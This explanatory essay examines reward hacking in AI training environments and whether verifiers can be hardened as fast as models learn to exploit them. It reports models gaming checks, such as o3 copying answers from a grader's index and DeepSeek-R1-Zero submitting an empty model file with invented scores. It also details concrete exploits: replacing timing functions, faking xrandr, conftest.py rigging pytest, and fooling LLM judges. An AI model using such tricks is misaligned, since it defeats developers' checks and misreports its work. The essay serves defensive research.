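# Can training environments be hardened as fast as AI models learn to exploit them?

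## Training environments, verifiers and exploits

A training environment for a language model consists of a task, a place to work on it, and an automatic check that scores the result. Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program or a second model does the scoring, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, describe environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

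Automatic scoring caused trouble well before language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The designers had wrongly assumed that points would track progress towards the finish. Researchers call this reward hacking. A language model with a command line has many more ways to do it than the boat-racing agent had, because it can edit files, read code others left behind and replace programs on its machine.

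### One task from instruction to reward

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes a case study from Terminal-Bench, a widely used collection of command-line tasks. The task involves Astropy, a Python library for astronomers that can compute a table showing which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. The instruction asks for a fix to that computation for models nested inside other models. Like every Terminal-Bench task, it has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software workspace), a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

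Builders usually make such repair tasks from the history of public software. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that they take a bug report and its fix, restore the code to its state before the fix, and keep tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model starts from the old code and reads files, runs commands and makes edits, trying again until it stops. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes a layout for terminal tasks in which the tests are introduced only at grading, when a script runs them and writes the reward, a 1 or a 0, to a file.

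The *policy* is the model being trained, which chooses the actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *verifier* is the program or model that decides how much reward a rollout earns, and the *environment* consists of the instruction, the workspace and the verifier. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a simple version of the training step. The policy produces several candidate solutions to the same problem, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make rewarded solutions more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. The reward doesn't show how the policy produced the solution, so, as Gui points out, training strengthens any behaviour that satisfies the tests, whether or not it solves the problem.

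An *exploit* is a way to earn the reward without doing what the instruction asks. An environment is *hackable* once someone has shown that at least one exploit works in it, and *hardening* means changing the environment so that exploits fail while valid solutions still pass. Some researchers count each successful attempt as an exploit, whereas Zeng and colleagues use the word only for the mechanism. The second usage is safer for counting, since one mechanism can succeed in hundreds of rollouts.

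Verifiers can reward an attempt that did not do the task (a *false pass*) or deny reward to a valid solution (a *false rejection*). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that expects 1/3 and rejects 12/36. Builders can avoid some false rejections by checking whether an answer has the required properties instead of comparing it with one stored answer. For instance, the Sudoku environment in *RLVE* (2025) accepts any grid that obeys the rules.

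Cai and colleagues also put the two errors into a small model, which helps to show why exploits are worse than ordinary noise. Let R* be 1 if the rollout really solved the task and 0 if it did not, and let R be the reward that the verifier gives. Write ρ₀ for the probability of a false pass on a failed attempt and ρ₁ for the probability of a false rejection of a good one. The average reward is then

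E[R | R*] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R* + ρ₀.

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a correct solution earns 0.8 on average and a failed one earns 0.1. Correct solutions still earn more, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. However, the formula assumes that error rates don't depend on an answer's content, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they can. An exploit is the extreme case, a type of rollout that gets a false pass nearly every time. A verifier with a tiny error rate on ordinary attempts can still have an exploit, and training moves the policy towards the attempts that the verifier wrongly passes.

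### Four kinds of flaw

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts exploits into six categories, and *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into eleven that overlap. For repair, it is enough to sort them into four kinds, according to which part of the environment is at fault.

A policy may be able to tamper with the checking code. KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, measures speed with a Python clock function. Because that function is an ordinary Python object, submitted code can replace it with one that always returns zero. The verifier then computes an infinite speedup, however slow the program is. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* and suggest moving the timing into a separate process that the policy cannot modify.

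Environment builders sometimes leave the answer where the model can find it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a coding environment in which a leftover build folder held a finished implementation, and the model copied it into the target directory. The verifier worked as designed and the copied code may well have been correct, but the model had not written it, and the reward reinforced its habit of searching the disk. Tasks like the Astropy one always carry this risk, because resetting a repository to an earlier state does not delete the later history, which can contain the fix. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model across 147 environments and auditing them during the run. Leaks were the most widespread problem, and they came most often through feedback text that the environment returned to the model.

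Tests can also cover too little. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, the task is to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between what the instruction requires and what the verifier checks, and it exists even without tampering. Such gaps seem to be common. Of the 3,632 successful attacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected on terminal tasks, 2,243 involved a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. The attacking models were told to cheat, so the figure shows what works against these verifiers but is weak evidence of how often a policy would do it unprompted.

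Where no program can check the answer, builders may use a language model as the judge, and judges can be misled. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge, which had the correct answer in front of it for comparison, rewarded them. In later tests a lone colon was sometimes enough. The judges they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and some did much better than others, so their error rates should not be read as current. The weakness has not gone away, though. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser that rewrote prompts to please a judge began wrapping every explanation in the judge's favourite vocabulary. The score went up, and precision at finding defects did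 not change at all. (The optimiser was rewriting a prompt here, and no model was in training.)

### Several flaws in one task

A single task can have more than one flaw, which greatly affects how long repair takes. Zhong and colleagues provide the clearest example. They had three frontier models attack 1,968 terminal tasks and found about one in six hackable. The models saw the instruction but not the verifier's code. In task 1219 of SETA, one of the collections they audited, a server with no monitor must run browser tests and capture screenshots at three screen sizes. The model has to install and configure a virtual display, after which the standard utility xrandr should report all three resolutions.

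The attacking models passed the verifier in three independent ways:

- They built empty software packages with the names of the required driver and utilities. The system's package manager then reported the software as installed.
- They started a dummy process whose name matched that of a running display server, and wrote marker files so that the startup script appeared to have succeeded.
- They replaced xrandr itself with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

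None of these sets up a display. The first two succeed because the check accepts a name or a marker file as proof that something works, which is a gap in coverage. The third is tampering, though with a program the check relies on rather than the check's own code. (Elsewhere, the paper lists the three as a spoofed binary, overwritten test files and hardcoded output; Zeng and colleagues repeat the version with packages, processes and binaries.) If a builder discovers the fake xrandr and adds a check that the program is genuine, the repair is sensible, but the other two routes stay open. So the number of repairs is, by itself, a poor measure of how exploitable an environment still is.

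### A comparison of rates

Whether hardening can keep up depends on how fast policies find exploits and training reinforces them, and on how fast builders find flaws, repair them and keep them out of new environments. The number of usable exploits falls with each effective repair. It rises when new environments introduce flaws and when a more capable policy becomes able to use old ones, so an environment can become more exploitable without anyone changing it.

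Some evidence supports each of these movements, nearly all of it from coding and terminal tasks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that hardening before training tests an environment only against the initial policy, and so misses flaws that surface after tens of training updates. This argument also favors the paper's own method, which repairs environments during training. Zhong and colleagues observe that new types of exploit appear with every generation of models, while the usual response has been to patch by hand after somebody notices. Laboratories also keep adding environments, including harder ones, so repair work has to grow with them, as Zeng and colleagues stress.

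*Avalon-M1* provides one data point on the speed of repair. Its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, with a round of auditing every one to three days. Some of those fixes were for crashes and misgraded tasks rather than exploits. The developers also concluded that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", since many types of flaw first came to light in rollouts and not in code review. But an exploit that shows up in a rollout may already have earned reward by the time anyone reads the log. Builders can also find exploits before the policy does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that screening environments with deliberate attacks revealed many exploit routes that its developers had not seen during training.

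Timing matters because a late fix may block an exploit without removing the model's habit of trying it. Gui gave frontier coding models 20 hard repair tasks in a sandbox without network access or the code's later history. Nearly every model still went looking for an existing answer. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in earlier environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment observed only finished models, so it could not trace the habit to their training.

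### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the strictest sense, "keeping pace" could mean that environments contain no exploits. No number of failed attacks can prove this. Zhong and colleagues declare a task "robust against the current hacker" after their attacker fails three times in a row, which rightly leaves open whether a different attacker would succeed. Some tasks can't meet this standard unless the infrastructure changes. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for a file to be overwritten several times before it is deleted. Inside a container, this leaves the same visible state as deleting the file without overwriting it, so a verifier that sees only that state can't detect the skipped step.

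A looser reading is that the remaining exploits are few enough to do no harm. This is probably what a developer in the middle of a training run cares about. It requires a threshold for how much reward a model can get from exploits before its abilities or conduct suffer. It also requires deciding what to count. An exploit affects training only if a policy finds it, and a single widely used exploit in a frequently sampled environment can have a large effect. The share of rewarded rollouts that are false passes is therefore a better measure of harm than the share of environments that are hackable.

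On the last reading, hardening keeps pace as long as the exploitable share does not rise as models improve. Even this is demanding, because stronger attackers will tend to find more exploits in unchanged environments, so builders have to keep improving the environments just to hold the share steady. This test also ignores the size of the share. Environments could pass with a steady 10 percent that may spoil three generations of models in a row, or fail because of a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent that might never matter. A fair measurement would also need attackers that improve along with the models being trained, since a fixed attacker would find a steady share even if newer models could exploit more.

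## How a policy finds an exploit and training spreads it

An exploit enters training through a single rewarded rollout. After the next update, the policy is slightly more likely to repeat it, and each repetition earns reward again. How quickly the exploit spreads depends on how rare it is at the start, how many attempts the policy gets, and what else earns reward on the same task.

### The odds of a first find

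Suppose that each rollout has the same probability p of finding a particular exploit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N rollouts finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts. The main training runs in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* had 160 updates with 256 rollouts each, or 40,960 rollouts in all, which gives a 98 percent chance of finding the exploit at least once. When Zeng and colleagues tested a one-off repair, they allowed 45 attacks on each environment, for a 0.45 percent chance of finding it. An auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

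The 98 percent figure applies to a flaw that all the environments share, such as a defect in a common test runner. The training run spread its rollouts over 256 environments, so each received about 160. If only one environment has the flaw, 160 rollouts have a 1.6 percent chance of finding it. If each environment had its own flaw of this rarity, training would find about four of the 256 flaws on average, while an audit with 45 attempts per environment would find about one. Finding four may be enough to start the policy cheating, whereas the audit would lead to the removal of only about one flaw.

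The formula also treats p as fixed, but p can rise as the policy becomes more capable, and rewarding one exploit can make similar ones more likely. This may partly explain why Zarov and colleagues still had so much to fix during the run, even though they had audited their environments before launch.

### Accident and reasoning

A policy can find an exploit by accident. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with deliberately exploitable verifiers, each of which it could compare with a secure one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that many of the apparent exploits in the group's training runs were honest but buggy attempts that passed and earned the reward because the tests covered too little.

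In other cases the model finds the exploit by inspecting its environment. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests models on realistic multi-step tasks without telling them to cheat. In one task, the model must pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. A run of OpenAI's o3 took only two calls because it listed the task folder, noticed an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented scores. In its reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to deliver a valid submission in limited time.

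Such explanations are common. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually about efficiency. Written reasoning can leave out what drove a choice, so the figure doesn't measure how many exploits were deliberate. But it does suggest that p doesn't depend on chance alone. A model that habitually looks around its workspace and reads any checker it finds will have a much higher p than one that goes straight to the task.

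### Why instructed attackers need fewer attempts

An auditor can raise p by telling a model to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured this effect by fine-tuning models on examples of 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 other types. When told to look, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, two openly available models, found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems, but Qwen fell below 5 percent. The value of p depends on both a model's ability to find exploits and how often it uses that ability, and only the second changed for Qwen.

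Information about known exploits or the verifier can also help a model cheat. Zeng and colleagues told three strong models to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their original form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70 percent of attempts with no further help, 95 percent with hints from publicly documented exploits, and 99 percent when it could read the verifier's source code. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, hints made no difference (23 percent either way), but access to the source code raised its success rate to 83 percent. At rates like these, a few deliberate attempts are more likely to find an exploit than thousands of ordinary rollouts.

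However, an attack success rate is the chance of finding *some* exploit, whereas p in the formula is the chance of finding a particular one. An attacker that takes the same easy route every time has a p near 1 for that route and perhaps near 0 for the others, which it has no reason to look for until someone closes the first. An attacker with a high success rate may therefore still have missed exploits that the policy will find.

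### How an update rewards a rare success

One rewarded exploit among thousands of rollouts would matter little if training gave every success the same weight. Many current methods don't. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, its *advantage* is

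Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a simpler formula for pass/fail rewards. If a share q of the group earns the reward, each rewarded attempt has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each unrewarded attempt has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)).

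Consider a group of 16 in which one attempt is an exploit:

| The other 15 attempts | Share rewarded | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 1/16 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 valid solutions, 7 failures | 9/16 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| All valid solutions | 16/16 | 0 | no failures |

(Some code divides by the sample standard deviation, the version that *SPPO* (2026) uses, which turns 3.87 into 3.75.)

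The exploit's advantage is more than four times as large when it is the only attempt that passes (top row) as when eight valid solutions also pass (middle row). In the middle row, each valid solution also has an advantage of 0.88, so together they receive eight-ninths of the positive advantage, while in the top row the exploit receives all of it. When every attempt passes, the exploit scores no higher than the valid solutions, so the update reinforces none of them. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks that the policy can't yet solve.

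Without an exploit, a model often learns nothing from such tasks, because when every attempt in a group fails, there are no differences in reward to learn from. For example, in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under a strict pass/fail rule. If an exploit appears in a training run like that, it may be almost the only behaviour that the algorithm reinforces.

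Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.44, a ratio of about two instead of more than four. Some researchers have proposed dropping the step for other reasons, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this also reduces the weight of hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from. The algorithm cannot favour rare valid solutions over rare exploits, because both receive a reward of 1.

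A large advantage does not guarantee that a behaviour spreads quickly, though. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, even though its formula should favour them, and suggests that biases in the optimiser may be the cause. The finding concerns correct solutions, but GRPO would presumably also rarely reinforce improbable exploits.

Still, the evidence on hard tasks mostly agrees with the arithmetic. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, early exploitation emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its tasks, which roughly double the tool calls in a typical honest solution (from 12 to 23) and leave the available exploits unchanged. All 13 models tested exploited the harder versions more often, with o3's rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. These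 models had already finished training, so this result concerns how they choose between honest work and a shortcut, and GRPO can't explain it directly. But it means that hard tasks raise p as well as the advantage.

### When exploitation takes off

Exploitation often stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly. In the unmitigated run of the online-repair study, it was nearly absent for 50 updates and rose sharply at update 72. The study took its tasks from CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding. Like CATCH, it first fine-tuned the policy on 8,000 honest and 3,000 cheating examples, so the policy did not have to discover cheating on its own. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) proposes that before any visible exploitation, a policy learns to judge whether an answer is correct and, separately, to predict whether the check will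 accept it.

One simple account is that common exploits spread early in training and rare ones spread late. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, tested this with a planted exploit in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and in each run the scoring secretly gave extra reward for one particular word. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56 percent of stories before training, reached half of them after 18 updates. "Copper", which started at 0.31 percent, took 45 updates. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16 percent, had reached 47.7 percent when the run ended after 100 updates.

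Prime Intellect's experiment supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. Its rarest word was still 16 times as common as the exploit in the calculation above, and at 128 stories per update the model would have produced it about once every five updates from the start. The published percentages also match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that the figure for "Tuesday" rests on a single story. The trend across the whole range is still convincing, but the counts are too small to establish the order of the rarest words.

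The more useful experiments kept the secret reward and varied the task. The model now had to write short texts that met a list of constraints, with "silver" as the planted word. When a text scored only if it met every constraint, which the model almost never managed, "silver" reached half the texts after 38 updates. When only the easiest constraint counted, which the model met from the start, this took 47 updates. It took longest, 77 updates, when the score was an average over seven constraints, which the model could improve gradually. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the task's reward and the secret one. If all the attempts at a task earn about the same score, because the task is too easy or impossible, the secret reward accounts for most of the remaining difference between them, so training reinforces the planted word.

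Easy tasks are fairly safe under a pass/fail check, because an exploit can't score higher than a valid solution. It therefore gains nothing on a task that everyone solves, as in the last row of the table above. Easy tasks aren't safe when an exploit can add reward on top of a perfect score, as Prime Intellect's secret word did and as an exploit might in an environment that rewards speed or counts points. This difference in reward explains why the result for easy tasks seems to conflict with the table.

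In one variation, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", and the planted word, "silver", took over more readily even though it breaks that rule. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so honest attempts soon stopped improving and only the secret reward was left to gain. A patch to a training environment can likewise help an exploit spread if it blocks the exploit only partly and makes honest success harder. Prime Intellect appears to have run each setting once, so small differences between settings may be chance.

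The largest set of training runs on the subject shows that chance matters a great deal. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded these 325 GRPO runs on programming puzzles with two small Qwen models. It defines onset as the first update at which at least half the rollouts are exploits. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so the policy could write its own version that passed anything. In the other runs, the policy could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

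Runs with identical settings reached onset at different times. A policy that exploited more often before training sometimes reached onset much later than one that had rarely exploited. Giving the policy more attempts at each puzzle made onset earlier, as the discovery formula predicts. So did putting easy puzzles first, which is common practice. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard puzzles are left together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the exploits.

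They also looked at how exploitation spreads from one task to another. In the hard-coding runs, the policy at first wrote many wrong programs that happened to pass the examples and few that listed the answers, but listing took over. One of the puzzles that contributed most to this spread was counting the ways to colour a grid. The policy's program returned the three results given in the prompt and zero for any other input. Writing such a program requires no understanding of the puzzle, which is probably why the method carries over so well to other tasks.

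SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for each puzzle, the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else, and learns from recorded runs how each batch of rewards shifts them. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the typical onset for eight unseen training set-ups of the larger one with an average error of 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. They then used the simulator to choose the order of the puzzles, and onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Nearly doubling the time before onset without changing a verifier would give builders more time for repairs. But every puzzle in a run shared one known loophole, and predicting the onset of an exploit that nobody has identified is much harder.

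The shared loophole may also explain why EleutherAI had the opposite experience. It trained Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on problems with 26 types of exploit, tried many variations, and found that the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In the run it describes, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't readily generalize cheating from one coding problem to another. But Deng and colleagues used smaller models from the same family, and exploitation took over in many of their runs. A policy can reuse the same trick when every problem has the same loophole, but with 26 types it has to discover each one separately or learn a general habit of looking for them.

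If this explanation is right, the variety of flaws in a set of environments slows the spread of exploits, and a defect in shared infrastructure is much more dangerous than the same defect in a single task. Slow learning in Qwen would also be poor evidence about other models. GPT-OSS carried the tendency over much more readily in EleutherAI's fine-tuning tests, and all these models are far smaller than the ones leading laboratories train.

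### What a comparison of finished models can show

Evidence from larger models comes mostly from outside the training process. The best-known comparison is in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested two DeepSeek models built on the same base model of 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, exploited 0.6 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.1 to 2.6 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent, are far apart, and the gap appears in all four families of tasks. (The rates for single families deserve less trust. The benchmark reports 0.4 percent for V3 on one of them, which is hard to square with ten instances of six steps each, where a single exploit would already be 1.7 percent.)

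Kunvar Thaman, the benchmark's author, acknowledges that the two models differ in all their training after the shared base, so the gap may not be due to reinforcement learning alone. The example answers used to train V3, but not R1-Zero, may have taught it to follow instructions in the expected way. If so, part of the gap comes from restraint that V3 acquired rather than exploits that R1-Zero learned. The comparison also doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training environments were hackable, which exploits it encountered there, or when it began to use them.

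Other developers' models show the same pattern, with rates of 0.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning. These pairs differ in even more ways than the DeepSeek models do. Reinforcement learning does not always produce a high rate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with it and had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks. On the harder versions, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 percent. The samples are too small for either increase to be statistically significant by itself, but both fit the rise across all 13 models.

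## How many environments are exploitable today

To estimate how many environments are exploitable, researchers usually tell a model to cheat on a public collection of tasks and count the tasks on which it succeeds. Their results range from a few percent of tasks to nearly all of them. Some collections are better built than others, but much of the range comes from differences in the attacker, what it could read, and how carefully the researchers checked its successes.

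### Three counts from one audit

Three papers by overlapping teams report the largest audit of terminal tasks. It covers the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, two related collections, and SETA, whose 1,376 automatically generated tasks make up most of the sample. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Bercovich and colleagues describe two stages. More than 40,000 attempts first turned up 395 tasks with at least one suspected exploit, and further attacks on those candidates confirmed 331 as hackable. In the resulting dataset, 4,848 attempts earned the reward. A language model acting as judge classed 3,632 of them as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. All three papers give the same number of exploits, but they disagree about how many tasks are hackable:

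| | Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| of these, in SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| of these, in the Terminal-Bench family | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 47 |
| Successful attacks | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different totals. Zhong and colleagues divide 323 hackable tasks by a total of 1,968 and get 16 percent, but they removed duplicates only from the hackable tasks. The original Terminal-Bench shares 88 tasks with version 2.0 and 20 with another of the collections, so the total should be 1,860, which makes their share 17.4 percent. Zeng and colleagues use 1,860 and get 22 percent.

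The remaining difference is 86 extra hackable tasks, all in the Terminal-Bench family, where the hackable share rises from 18 to 35 percent. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase in their main text or audit appendix. The paper lists the same three attacker models, so newer attackers don't account for it. Counting shared tasks twice would not be enough either, since the April dataset has only 107 entries from this family, including duplicates. The new total of 409 tasks is also larger than the 395 candidates that reached the second stage. If the 3,632 exploits are the ones in the published dataset, they cannot come from 409 different tasks. Perhaps the October count includes exploits from the first stage or from later tests, or perhaps it is a mistake. Until someone explains it, 17 to 18 percent is the better-supported figure, because it matches a public list of tasks with recorded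 attacks on each.

That figure still depends on the judge. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit by hand and found no errors. This suggests that few of the recorded exploits are actually honest solutions, but checking only confirmed exploits could not reveal any that the judge had mistaken for honest work. Many of the recorded exploits are blatant. One task required a script that diagnoses failing disks from their diagnostic data, and the attacker's script relied on file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". In another, the verifier searched a configuration file for a required setting, and the attacker added the setting as a comment, which has no effect on the system.

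### Comparing exploits with the reference solution

Software-repair tasks allow a stricter test because each comes with a known correct fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 repair tasks from public Python projects. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. It wrote 127 patches, and 25 passed. These covered 14 of the 49 tasks, so the first version of the paper reported that 28.6 percent of the tasks were hackable.

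For the second version, Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model wrote. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference fix. Two of these copies matched it line for line, and the third differed only in using "return None" instead of "return". That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent. The remaining exploits included a patch that set security variables only for the file names used in the test.

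So a passing patch from a model that was trying to cheat is not necessarily an exploit. When a fix is only a few lines long, the shortest passing patch may be the fix itself. This happens more often when the attacker can't see the fix it is supposed to avoid. Rajan ran a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the reference excerpt and three times without it. With the excerpt, 6 of 141 passing patches were copies of the reference fix, and without it, 28 of 91 were. Memorization may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents GPT-5.2 reproducing the fix for one of the three wrongly flagged tasks from a fragment of its description. A policy in training doesn't normally see the reference fix either, so the audits that imitate training most closely have the greatest need to check whether passing patches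 are copies of that fix.

The original 14 flags have only limited independent support. Across 134 published sets of results, models passed the flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the tests were weak. But tasks chosen at random produced a gap that large 8 percent of the time, and removing the three false flags cut the gap to 7.6 points.

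Comparison with the reference can also be too strict, since a patch that behaves differently on some obscure input may be a valid alternative. Rajan therefore also counted only the tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report describes:

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
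| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 28 to 29 (58%) | 9 to 12 (22%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 14 to 18 (32%) | 3 to 7 (10%) |

(The ranges cover three runs, and the percentages in those rows are averages.)

The hackable share of the same 49 tasks, with the same tests, can thus be 8 percent or 58 percent. Combining the three runs in the middle row brings the total to 35 hackable tasks, or 71 percent. The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures should be generalized to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. There is even less evidence for R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. Of 16 usable tasks, between two and four were hackable. The exact number is uncertain because the saved records contain only excerpts of the exploit files.

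Rajan later attacked several newer benchmarks and counted an attack as successful only if its patch or output failed an additional check that the reference passed. On SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 of 100 sampled tasks were hackable, even though its maintainers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks. One exploit was a query rewriter that was just a lookup table for the 16 queries in the tests. In another 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests but the additional checks could not determine whether it was an exploit. The shares were lower on DeepSWE, another set of repair tasks (9 of 112), and on Terminal-Bench 4.1 (2 of 62, both exploited only after the attacker had read the verifier). The newer terminal tasks may well be harder to exploit than those in version 2.0, but the attacker usually had only two attempts at each task, one with the verifier's code and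 one without.

### Flaws that a whole benchmark shares

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, asked how high a score an attacker could get without solving any of the tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and write a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model under evaluation. The exploits scored close to 100 percent on nine of the ten benchmarks they audited.

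One exploit of SWE-bench takes nine lines of code. The benchmark runs its tests with pytest, a program that automatically loads any settings file called conftest.py. Before grading, SWE-bench restores the original test files but leaves other files the model has added. A model can therefore submit a conftest.py that changes every test result to a pass.

BenchJack also scored close to 100 percent on an 89-task release of Terminal-Bench, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found 13 hackable tasks among the 89 in version 2.0. Zhong's attackers could not read the verifier and attacked each task separately, and most of the exploits they found were specific to one task. BenchJack's agent read the grading code and looked for a weakness that all the tasks shared. Most of the 219 flaws that Wang and colleagues report affect either a single task or an entire benchmark.

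Counting hackable tasks gives shared flaws great weight, because one careless decision in a 500-task benchmark makes all 500 tasks hackable. For training, that weight is partly justified, because a policy is more likely to find a shared flaw than an isolated one. But the results apply to the public grading code of these benchmarks. A lab that runs the same tasks on its own infrastructure may have fixed the shared flaws or introduced others.

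### Tests that reject valid work

Some well-known figures for broken benchmarks mostly measure how often tests reject correct solutions, rather than how often they accept wrong ones. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

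These are false rejections, but Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass. The figure is also 59.4 percent of only the 138 problems, or about 16 percent of all 500 in the benchmark. Because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, the audit was unlikely to reveal tests that are too easy to pass.

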